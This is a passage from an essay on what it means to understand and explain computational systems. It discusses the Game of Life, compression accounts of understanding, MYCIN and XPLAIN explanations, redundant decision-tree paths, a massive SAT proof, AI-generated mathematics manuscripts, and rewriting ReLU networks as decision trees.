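Copying a system is not enough to understand it. The clerk who copies the breast-tissue network reproduces it perfectly but learns nothing about mammograms or networks. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, mentions "being able to build" as one possible definition of understanding. He also quotes a joke that the best model of a cat would be another cat, and preferably the same cat. That model would be perfectly accurate, but a biologist would still have all the questions she started with.

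McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, made a related argument about the trained networks that psychology researchers were using to model human abilities. He argued that these networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories. Suppose a network pronounces written words as accurately as people do and makes the same kinds of mistakes. A theory of reading has to identify which features of the process lead to the mistakes and which are incidental. The network has features of both kinds, and its designers may be unable to tell them apart, because they chose the number of neurons and the training words but not the weights. A psychologist who writes a program by hand to express a theory she already holds knows which lines come from the theory and which only make the program run.

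She might reply that her theory is about how people learn to read, and that the network tests it. That is reasonable, but the theory then explains how training produces a skilled reader without explaining what that reader does when reading a word.

Being able to step through a process is not enough to understand it either, even in a rule system. If codes like "X17" replaced every term in the lending rules, a clerk could still work out each decision by hand without knowing that the rules were about loans. Kalmykov and Kalmykov exclude this case by requiring the terms to have exact meanings drawn from a general theory of the subject, a property they call semantic transparency.

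Being able to build something is more convincing evidence of understanding only when it requires knowing what the parts do. A person can assemble a radio from a kit by following the diagram without knowing why it needs a capacitor. She would show more understanding if she could design the circuit herself or change it to receive a different station.

### The Game of Life

Someone who knows all the parts of a system and how they interact may still be unable to predict what the whole will do. The usual example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and the writer Martin Gardner made famous in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time by the same rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell stays alive if two or three are, and otherwise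 dies.

Some patterns are easy to work out. In a horizontal row of three live cells, each end cell has one live neighbour and dies, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells just above and below the middle cell each have three live neighbours and come alive. The row therefore becomes a column, which turns back into a row at the next step.

Other patterns are hard to predict. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, discusses the R pentomino, a group of five live cells that spreads irregularly and scatters debris across the grid. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps, it settles into a stable arrangement that fits within an area of 51 by 109 cells.

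Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rule and external conditions, but only by simulation. In a closed system like Life, the only external condition is the starting pattern. He argues that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the same steps, so the need for simulation doesn't come from human slowness. No one has proved that there is no shortcut for the R pentomino in particular, but no algorithm can determine, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This follows because Conway showed that Life patterns can form a universal computer, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt.

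In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau compares Life with two automata that anyone can predict indefinitely far ahead without running them. Both have the same grid as Life, and their rules are only slightly simpler. In All Life, every cell is alive at the next step, whatever the state of its neighbours. In Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if it has at least one live neighbour, and live cells never die, so a square of live cells grows from every live cell.

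Averages are hard to derive as well. Suppose that live cells are scattered at random and make up a fraction p of the grid. From the chances of having two or three live neighbours, the expected fraction alive at the next step is

84p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p⁴(1 − p)⁵.

If p is 0.3, this gives 0.34, which is correct on average. Feeding each result back into the formula leads to a stable value of 0.37. But when Life runs from a random start on a large grid, only about 3% of the cells are alive once it has settled. The formula goes wrong after the first step because neighbouring cells share neighbours, so their states become related and the live cells are no longer scattered at random. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) reports a failure of this general kind, in which a model that predicted the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of cells was significantly wrong. Simple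 models of the averages did well, but only after Schmickl had fitted them to simulation data.

People nonetheless understand a lot about Life. They know, for example, that a five-cell pattern called a glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so they can predict without a simulation that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will move 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps. They also know of "guns", which produce gliders at regular intervals, and "eaters", which destroy them, and have combined these patterns into working logic gates. The builders know the roles of the parts they use, but the useful parts are gliders and guns rather than individual cells. Someone can therefore know Life's rule without being able to build an AND gate.

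This is awkward for Kalmykov and Kalmykov, because the AI they propose is itself a cellular automaton. As a precedent, they offer an ecological model that they made by replacing the rules of a Game of Life program. Each cell is a small habitat, which an individual occupies for one step and which then takes one step to recover. Individuals do not move, and a species spreads by reproducing into neighbouring cells. All the species need exactly the same resources. The Kalmykovs report that such species can coexist indefinitely under conditions where ecologists had thought this impossible.

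Anyone can check why a particular habitat changed occupants at a particular step, which is an advantage over most neural networks. But coexistence is a property of the whole grid and is not obvious from the rules. The Kalmykovs describe the automaton as fusing local inferences into one global conclusion at each step, which in practice means that the computer applies the rules to every cell.

If running a model on a computer counts as reproducing it, then trained networks also satisfy their definition, because the computer starts from individual neurons and takes every connection into account. If the model must be reproduced in the imagination alone, then their own automaton does not satisfy the definition. In a discussion of board games, they concede that human imagination cannot handle all the pieces on every turn, and they credit computers with making it possible to update every cell at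 once.

They could instead appeal to semantic transparency, since "occupied by species 2" has a clear meaning and 0.42 at neuron 456 does not. This distinguishes their model from a typical network, but semantic transparency only requires that the parts have clear meanings, not that anyone can reproduce the whole. Thousands of parts with clear meanings can still behave in ways that nobody expected.

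The objection has limits. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that a system can be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation is essentially shorter than running it, and still be predictable. One of Bedau's own examples helps to show why. In a version of Life where live cells survive only if they have exactly three live neighbours, patterns quickly shrink to a few static or blinking remnants. Someone who has watched several runs can predict that the next pattern will collapse, though not exactly what will remain. Many rule systems are also very different from Life. The lending engine takes at most two rounds to reach an approval, and a person can tell from the rules alone what it will do with any applicant.

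### Understanding what nobody could build

People can understand a process that they can model but not physically rebuild. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards against the stars for several weeks, because the Earth is on a faster inner orbit and overtakes it. Astronomers understand this motion although they cannot build a planet, and they can reproduce it in a model of the two orbits, on paper or in a computer. The Kalmykovs' definition allows for this, and so does Feynman's line if "creating" something is read as deriving it.

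Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, uses the same motion to argue that understanding does not require an explanation. A person might understand it better from a video or an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system) than from a written explanation, yet be unable to put what she learned into words. She probably could not build the orrery either. If remembering what the orrery did counts as rebuilding the motion in her imagination, then almost any visual memory counts as rebuilding.

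Páez also mentions subway maps. A subway map gets distances and tunnel routes wrong, but it correctly shows which lines meet at which stations. A passenger can use it to find another way home if her usual line closes, even though she could not rebuild the railway. People can also start to understand a machine by adjusting a lever or a button and watching the effects, without being able to build one.

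These people can answer some questions about what would happen if things were different, which is what Woodward asks of an explanation. Páez treats this ability as a sign of understanding. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause most global warming knows why the Earth is getting warmer, but Páez would say that he does not understand why if he has no idea what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Rebuilding a process is an excellent way to gain this ability, because the builder can change any part and see what happens, but it is not the only way and is often far more than anyone needs.

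Understanding also comes in degrees, as *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) emphasises. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it may count as understanding the orbit in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. Being able to rebuild something could be a sign of unusually good understanding without being a minimum requirement for understanding it.

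Páez thinks that changing a neural network's inputs and watching its outputs supports only weak generalisations, and that proper reasoning about what would happen otherwise depends on knowing how the model works. He recommends giving people a simpler model that approximates the network, because he thinks a true causal explanation of an opaque network's decision is out of reach. One of his reasons is that training involves randomness. This seems weak, because randomness in training does not prevent anyone from finding out what the finished network's weights do. His other reason, that a network may have millions of interdependent values, is harder to dismiss.

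### Short code and long weights

The same complexity is central to Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. They argue that people understand how networks learn much better than they understand what networks have learned. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and they understand that code.
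2. Meaningful understanding of a system requires a compact description of it.
3. What a trained network knows is in its millions of weights, for which nobody has a compact description and perhaps nobody can.
4. So people can understand the code that produces the network but, at least for now, not the trained network.

The first step is hard to deny, since lecturers teach this code to students and engineers adapt it to new tasks. Lillicrap and Kording add that the code is much more useful than the weights for changing the system, because a trained network's weights are of little use beyond the task it already performs.

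They support the third step by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have written instructional books about Go for a very long time without reducing good play to a short list of rules. Whichever few rules a writer chose first, the remaining ones would still improve a player's game considerably. Recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a system must store them to know them.

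Experiments also provided some evidence. Researchers had tried to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. A person could not read and understand even these compressed networks. This evidence dates from 2019 and shows only what the methods of the time could do. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand such a network.

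The second step is the most controversial. Lillicrap and Kording present it partly as an impression among people who work on machine learning, and they leave open whether there might be a way to reason about systems that have no compact description. Thompson objects that what scientists find intelligible depends on their tools and training and changes over time. A true explanation might be complicated, and a preference for simple ones could lead researchers away from it. She would treat intelligibility as one consideration in the search for true explanations rather than a fixed requirement. That seems right about explanations, but it only partly answers Lillicrap and Kording. They are asking what people can grasp, and an explanation may be true even if nobody can ever grasp it.

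A different problem is that a system's knowledge may be incompressible even though the system uses it in a simple way. Nobody can reduce a large dictionary to a few lines, but most people understand how a dictionary works: words are listed alphabetically, each followed by its meaning. A network may have a similarly compact method for storing and retrieving facts about balloons. If so, people could understand the method without surveying all the facts.

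The argument from the world's complexity also applies to rule systems. Lillicrap and Kording describe both tic-tac-toe and Go in terms of rules, and the two differ in how many rules they have. A program that recognised thousands of kinds of objects by explicit rules would also have to contain the facts about balloons. On this argument, a system is hard to understand largely because of how much information it has to contain, so a small network for a simple task may be easier to understand than a large set of rules for a complicated one.

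### Understanding as compression

Some philosophers go further than Lillicrap and Kording and treat compactness as a large part of understanding. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) is the best-known statement of this view. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it, someone understands a set of observations if she has an explanation that is more concise than the observations and lets her reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, a person who knows a pendulum's equation of motion and where it started doesn't need a long table of its positions.

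Requiring compression improves on the plain rebuilding account in one respect, because it rules out a copied set of weights, which reproduces a network exactly but is as long as the original. Training code compresses a network less than it appears to, because it cannot reproduce the network without the training data, which can be far longer than the code. Lillicrap and Kording recognise this when they divide the description of a network into compact principles and incompressible data.

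But short descriptions do not always help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file does not generally give anyone more understanding than the original file. They conclude that explanations are only those compressions that help people understand. That is sensible as a remark about explanations, but it would be circular as a definition of understanding. Similarly, Life's rule and the positions of the R pentomino's five cells take up a few lines and determine all 1,103 steps, yet somebody who has read those lines still does not know whether the pattern stops growing. To find out, she has to work through the steps one at a time, although somebody who knows about gliders can skip most of them.

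In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain revises Bedau's definition, arguing that a large-scale state is weakly emergent only if it is compressible as well as impossible to derive without simulation. A glider is compressible because a shape and a direction of travel describe it completely. Describing a patch of disorder might require listing every cell.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest a practical test of whether people have found the right compact description of a network. A programmer should be able to use it to write a strong image-recognition or Go network directly, without any training. The description would be a kind of language, somewhere between the individual weights and the overall task. A copy of the weights, even a compressed one, would not help anyone pass this test. Nobody had such a language in 2019, and attempts to rebuild real networks have concentrated on small parts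 of them.

The test is demanding, however, because the programmer would need to know about Go as well as networks. She might understand exactly how a network stores and combines board patterns, and still fail because she does not know which patterns are worth storing. A programmer who tried to write an equally strong Go player in if-then rules would have the same difficulty, because even if she understood the language perfectly, she would not know which rules to write.

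## How rule-based systems explain their conclusions

MYCIN's builders wanted doctors to be able to question its advice. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that specialists and other users are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. MYCIN's explanations came directly from its rules and a record of how it had used them. They answered some questions well, but doctors and students had other questions that MYCIN could not answer from its rules.

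### Asking MYCIN why and how

The lending engine works forwards from the facts to a conclusion, whereas MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism from a patient's blood. It looks up the rules that could help achieve that goal. If it has no information about one of a rule's conditions, finding out becomes a new goal, which it pursues by trying further rules or prompting the doctor. It stores the goals in a tree, along with the rules it tried for each one, which of them succeeded and why the others failed.

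Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) reprint part of a consultation in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, their book about the project. After 14 other questions, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. It asks because of Rule 037, which has four conditions:

- the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test);
- it is rod-shaped;
- it can grow with or without oxygen;
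- the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

If all four conditions hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

When MYCIN asks a question, the doctor can type WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN moves one step up the tree. It replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037 with the three conditions it has already established and the one still open. A second WHY moves up again, to Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the oxygen condition, it cites Rule 027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 to growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 to growth only without it.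 If the doctor asks about the staining test, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the question's number.

MYCIN generates its explanations by using templates to translate its rules into English. Its developers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a template that shows what its parts mean. A new rule built from the same functions therefore needs no separately written explanation.

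Doctors could also ask MYCIN questions after the consultation. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor had given *E. coli* a certainty of 0.30, and three rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. A single rule gave another kind of bacteria, *Bacteroides*, a certainty of 0.70. *E. coli* would therefore have ranked second if the third rule had failed. The doctor had to work this out from the two answers, because MYCIN listed the rules that contributed but did not rerun the case without them.

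If a doctor asks why MYCIN did not reach a particular conclusion, MYCIN searches for the rules that could have produced it and reports what prevented their use. The lending program would need a similar method to explain a refusal, since it refuses applicants by default when it fails to derive "approve".

### What the rules leave out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, later tried to use its rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), he writes that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. His best-known example, a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, had puzzled him for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls an essay he wrote in April 1975 about why the rule was so hard to understand.

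MYCIN can print its rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but it has no information about why the child's age matters. Clancey supplies the missing steps: tetracycline collects in growing bones, this discolours the permanent teeth, and people don't want discoloured teeth. The program works just as well without these steps, because they are the same for every child. But a doctor who knows them can tell when to break the rule, for example when a child has a dangerous infection that no other available drug would cure.

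When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors were not deliberately holding anything back, but they often could not answer, or did so slowly and tentatively. Justification also has no obvious stopping point, because someone could ask for an explanation of every step until the answers were about chemical bonds. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already accept. Some rules, such as the one concluding that a male patient is not pregnant, need hardly any justification.

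A different problem is that MYCIN follows a strategy that none of its rules state. Rule 535 has five conditions: the patient has meningitis, the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If they all hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checks them in the order they were written, and each unknown condition starts a new investigation. It therefore finds out whether the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial, which is a sensible strategy because it moves from the general to the specific.

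The age condition prevents MYCIN from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. MYCIN prints it the same way as the other conditions, so a student could easily conclude that being over 17 makes these bacteria more likely.

MYCIN collects all the rules that bear on a goal and tries them in numerical order, which has no medical reason behind it. If a student wants to know why MYCIN asked about alcohol before steroids, the true answer may be that alcoholism appears in Rule 535 and steroids in Rule 543.

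A user might therefore want to know which rule fired, why that rule is in the program, or why MYCIN tried things in a certain order. The trace shows which rule fired, but not why the rule is there. It also shows the order of events, but not whether an expert chose that order or it depends on the numbering. In Dretske's terms, the trace records the patient's age, which is a triggering cause of MYCIN's advice about tetracycline, but not the structuring cause, which includes the facts about teeth.

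Clancey's solution was to reorganise the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which states its strategy separately in general terms. For instance, it considers the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones. Students can then see the strategy, and developers don't have to build it into dozens of medical rules.

### Keeping a record of how a program was written

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to recover the missing justifications. His subject was digitalis, a heart drug that is hard to prescribe because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one. An existing program, the Digitalis Advisor, recommended doses and explained them by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, it reported that it had set the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67 and added myxedema to a list of reasons. This explanation accurately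 described what the program had done but gave no medical reason for lowering the dose.

Swartout compares such programs to a recipe. Someone can bake a good cake by following the steps without knowing what the baking powder does. Whoever wrote the recipe presumably knew, just as the programmers knew why the dose should be lower, but the code runs equally well without that information.

His solution was to have a computer write the program and keep a record of how it did so. XPLAIN starts with two kinds of medical knowledge. The domain model contains causal facts. For example, low potassium, high calcium and extra digitalis all make it more likely that some other part of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous irregular heartbeat. The domain principles are general methods for treating patients. One of them goes roughly like this:

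- Goal: anticipate a drug's toxic effects.
- When it applies: some finding about a patient can cause a dangerous change, and more of the drug can cause the same change.
- Method: if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise leave the dose alone.

XPLAIN starts with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals, including anticipating toxic effects. It compares the principle with the causal facts, finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit it, and writes an instruction for each. It keeps dividing goals until only basic operations remain, such as multiplying two numbers. This produces a working program and a tree that connects every instruction to the goals, principles and facts behind it.

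When the finished program asks for a patient's potassium level, the doctor can ask why. XPLAIN finds the current instruction in the tree and explains that low potassium and extra digitalis have the same dangerous effect, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the next question is about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer and says the reasoning is the same as for potassium.

Writing the program in this way also exposed a medical error. The old Digitalis Advisor treated myxedema as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, as low potassium does. But myxedema did not fit the new principle, because its effect did not combine with the others in the required way. Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys. It therefore belonged in the part of the program that estimates how much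 of the drug remains in the body. The old program's explanations of how it handled myxedema matched its code, so comparing the two could not have revealed the error.

XPLAIN can justify only part of its advice. For a patient with high calcium, it multiplies the dose by 0.8, which in one example lowers it from 0.25 to 0.20. It can explain why the dose should be lower, but not why it should be lower by a fifth. The causal facts do not include numbers, so XPLAIN prompts the developer for them. It also accepts the causal facts without any justification. XPLAIN does not address confusion about what the program's questions mean. In an informal trial of the Digitalis Advisor, a user had to say whether a patient's kidney function was stable, but did not know whether "stable" could include function that was steady but abnormal.

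Swartout's work suggests that we can explain a program by describing how it was made, but only if the record includes the reasons for each step. Those reasons are hard to recover from finished code because, as Swartout points out, a system that tried would need the same medical knowledge that XPLAIN starts with, and it might find several derivations that fit the code equally well.

Even a complete record of how engineers trained a neural network would give no reason for an individual weight except that it helped the network fit the data. Symbolic systems can have the same problem. MYCIN's rules did not include the reasons behind them, and when an algorithm learns rules from data, there may be no reason to record except that the rules fitted the data.

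### Decision paths with irrelevant tests

A decision tree is the usual example of such a learned symbolic system. It puts a case through a series of tests, and each result leads either to another test or to a decision. Many people consider decision trees the most interpretable models in machine learning because the path a case follows seems to explain the decision, though the path may include irrelevant tests.

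Suppose a decision tree has to output 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. It tests x₁ first and outputs 1 if x₁ is 1. Otherwise it tests x₂ and outputs its value. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the path is "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1". But the sufficient reason is just x₂ = 1, because the output would have been 1 whatever x₁ was.

Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche proposed sufficient reasons as explanations for classifiers in 2018, and Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and others soon developed ways to compute them with automated reasoning tools. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) apply them to decision trees. They prove that for some functions every possible tree has redundant paths, and that there is no limit to how much longer a path can be than the explanation it contains. For example, a tree for "x₁ or x₂" that tests x₁ first has a redundant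 test when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and testing x₂ first only moves the redundancy to the case where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. If 20 inputs are joined by "or", the longest path has 20 tests, but when the last input tested is 1, that input alone explains the output.

One of their examples is easier to follow as a loan decision. A lender approves anyone who owns a house. It also approves anyone who has a guarantor or savings, provided they also have a job or a pension. The decision tree checks these five facts in that order and skips any it does not need. It checks all five for an applicant who has savings and a pension but no house, guarantor or job. If the lender gave her the whole path as the explanation, it would say that it approved her because she has no house, no guarantor, savings, no job and a pension, and she might reasonably think that being unemployed had helped.

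To find a sufficient reason, an algorithm can go through the facts on the path one at a time and ask whether the decision still follows without each one:

1. If the house is unknown, the tree still approves her either way, so the algorithm drops that fact.
2. The guarantor makes no difference either, because her savings are enough, so it drops that too.
3. If her savings are also unknown, she might have neither savings nor a guarantor, and the tree could refuse her. The algorithm keeps the savings.
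4. It drops the job, because she has a pension.
5. It keeps the pension, because without it she might have no income at all.

This leaves "savings and a pension". The time this takes grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of inputs, so finding one minimal reason this way is fast, though finding the smallest possible one can be much harder. This is an advantage over most neural networks, but it comes from the structure of trees, and rule systems in general do not have it. For arbitrary logical formulas, no known method of checking whether a few facts guarantee the result is fast in every case.

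Izza and colleagues found redundant paths in almost all the trees they examined from several learning algorithms, including algorithms designed to produce the smallest or sparsest trees. They also found them in trees that textbooks and research papers print as examples. Some paths had many more redundant tests than tests in the sufficient reason. Only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundancy, and the researchers think such functions are unlikely to occur in practice.

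They conclude that decision trees ought not to count as interpretable if being interpretable means having short explanations. This seems too strong, since their own algorithm finds a short explanation in a negligible amount of time. But they do show that the path is an unreliable explanation even though it is an accurate trace. The tree did check whether the applicant had a job, just as MYCIN does check whether a patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism.

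Strictly speaking, the age condition is part of any sufficient reason based on Rule 535, because the rule would not fire for a ten-year-old alcoholic. But the condition becomes redundant if we assume that no patient under 17 is an alcoholic. One of the methods that Izza and colleagues describe lets people exclude such combinations. Whether a condition is irrelevant therefore depends on which cases we think can occur.

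### Justifying answers that a solver found by searching

Many newer symbolic systems do not follow a fixed sequence of rules. In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules that describe what a solution must look like, and a general-purpose solver searches for sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. To plan how to stack blocks, for instance, the programmer states that exactly one move happens at each step, that a moved block ends up in its new place, and that nobody can move a block with another on top of it. The solver might then find a plan that moves block a to the table, b onto c, and then a onto b.

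A trace of the solver would not help most people much, because it would consist largely of guesses and dead ends. Researchers therefore construct a justification after the solver has finished. They take a fact in the answer set, find a rule that supports it, and do the same for that rule's conditions until they reach facts that the user supplied. According to *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), a recent tool called xclingo can explain why *a* ends up on *b* by listing *a*'s two moves and the resulting changes in its position.

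This explanation is weaker than MYCIN's HOW because it proves that the conclusion follows from the rules without showing how the solver reached it. The list of moves also doesn't explain why the plan begins by moving `a` out of the way. xclingo does not explain conditions that hold only because the solver could not derive something, so it would have difficulty explaining the lending program's refusals.

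### Does leaving out detail help people?

Justifications can also be too long. Saribatur and colleagues study two ways to shorten them, removing details and grouping several into one. In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. Flowers that live in water or mud need water. If every flower under consideration has spiky leaves, the explanation can leave out that condition. It can also replace "water" and "mud" with "water or mud", since both lead to the same conclusion. The simplified program must give the same results as the original for every case in a chosen set, apart from the details that were removed or grouped.

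"Irrelevant" has a looser meaning here than for sufficient reasons. Spiky leaves are part of any sufficient reason for the scent, because a flower without them might have no scent. In the looser sense, they are irrelevant only as long as no such flower appears.

The researchers tested these simplifications online. Participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each with six attributes. For each kind, they saw two examples that belonged to the class, with explanations, and then classified six new ones without explanations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of explanation: full (19 people), grouped (19), with details removed (15), or grouped and with details removed (44). They report 99 participants, although the groups add up to 97.

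| Compared with full explanations | Accuracy | Answer time |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping only | significantly higher (p = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Removal only | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Both | significantly higher (p = 0.016) | significantly shorter (p = 0.018) |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping improves understanding and removal reduces effort. The evidence that removal reduces effort is indirect. People who received both simplifications were faster than those who received only grouping (p = 0.017), which suggests that removal made the difference, but the small group that received only removal showed no significant effect. The evidence about accuracy is not strong either, because the overall difference between the groups only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The researchers also mention no correction for comparing several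 pairs of groups. A simple correction for the six possible pairs would require p to be below 0.0083, which neither result meets.

The design may also have favoured the shorter explanations. The researchers used all the examples, including those in the test, to decide which details were irrelevant, so the shorter explanations showed people which attributes they could safely ignore in the test. A lender or a hospital would not know its future cases, and might remove a detail that later turned out to matter. No group saw the examples without any explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much the full explanations helped.

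The simplifications did not significantly affect people's confidence, and all four groups rated their explanations about equally useful. If the improvement in accuracy is real, researchers who had only asked people for their opinions would have missed it.

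## When there are too many rules or steps to follow

Shortening an explanation works only if a short one exists. Some symbolic programs produce reasoning that is far too long for anyone to read, even though every step is explicit and a computer can confirm that each one is correct.

### A proof that takes up 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether we can divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that we cannot. We can divide the numbers from 1 to 7,824 this way, but not if we include 7,825.

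They first translated the question into logic. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 becomes two conditions, that at least one of its three variables is true and that at least one is false. The numbers up to 7,825 give 18,944 conditions. If a number belongs to only one triple, we can ignore that triple, because we can place the number last and put it in whichever group splits the triple. Removing these triples repeatedly left 14,672 conditions on 3,745 numbers.

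A program called a SAT solver then searched for values that satisfy every condition. It sets some variables, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. To make the search manageable, the researchers split it into a million cases, each of which assigns between 12 and 49 numbers to groups, and then split every case again. None of the cases had a solution. The computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processors.

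The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Reading it at 25 characters a second without a break would take about 250,000 years. Heule and his colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte certificate. Anyone can use it to reconstruct the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check the proof in another 16,000.

Checking the proof gives mathematicians a good reason to believe the theorem. A separate program confirms each step, so they don't have to trust the solver. They still have to trust the translation into logic, but the code for that is only 19 lines long. However, they don't learn from the check why the theorem is true. Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information", and they ask whether a proof that people can read exists.

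They do offer a short answer to why the limit is 7,825. The two groups are interchangeable, so we can assume 2,520 is in the first. Then every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 has 5,180 and 5,865 in the first group, and 625 and 7,800 in the second. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either group would complete a triple. This is a good but partial contrastive explanation, because the computation is the only known reason those four numbers must be in those groups. The explanation also would not help anyone predict where a division into three groups would fail.

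The proof meets the Kalmykovs' requirement of semantic transparency because every variable has an exact meaning, but nobody can follow it. The solver also contained constants that nobody could justify in principle. The researchers call these constants, which guide the splitting, "magic". They tuned them by hand and chose them because they worked. The tuning cut the estimated running time from 300,000 processor-hours to 35,000.

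### Hundreds of proofs from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of heavy computing each. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

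The proofs without a Lean version are less certain. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Independent mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most striking claims.

If a proof passes the Lean check, the theorem follows from the axioms, provided that the Lean statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The manuscript is written as an ordinary research paper, so it may also help a mathematician see why the theorem is true. But neither the check nor the manuscript explains why the model found this argument when people had not. To explain that, we would need to know what happened inside the model, and many different processes could have led to the same correct proof.

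The Pythagorean triples are the opposite case. Anyone can find out how the solver reached its result, because its method is public and it recorded its steps, but the record gives very little insight into the theorem. So we can have an explanation of how a system reached its answer without an explanation of the answer itself, and vice versa.

OpenAI also seems to treat verifying a proof and describing the model's reasoning as separate tasks. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, it provided a Lean certificate for each argument and, separately, a model's narration of its thinking. The October release includes abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results. A Lean check of the proof is no evidence that such a summary is faithful to that reasoning.

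### Turning a network into a decision tree

Many neural networks can be rewritten exactly as rules. These networks usually use an activation function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs a unit's total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs.

Suppose a lender's network has two ReLU units. As before, x₁ is income divided by repayments and x₂ is the number of missed payments. The first unit's total is x₁ − 2, and the second's is 2x₂ − x₁. The lender approves if the first unit's output minus the second's is more than 1.

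| First unit (on if x₁ > 2) | Second unit (on if 2x₂ > x₁) | First output minus second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | refuse |
| on | off | x₁ − 2 | approve if x₁ > 3 |
| off | on | x₁ − 2x₂ (always negative) | refuse |
| on | on | 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 2 | approve if x₁ − x₂ > 1.5 |

A decision tree can make exactly the same decisions as the network by testing whether x₁ is more than 2, then whether 2x₂ is more than x₁, and then applying the formula in the matching row. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends this to deeper networks. Once the first layer's pattern is known, each total in the second layer is also a weighted sum of the original inputs, so the tree can test it next.

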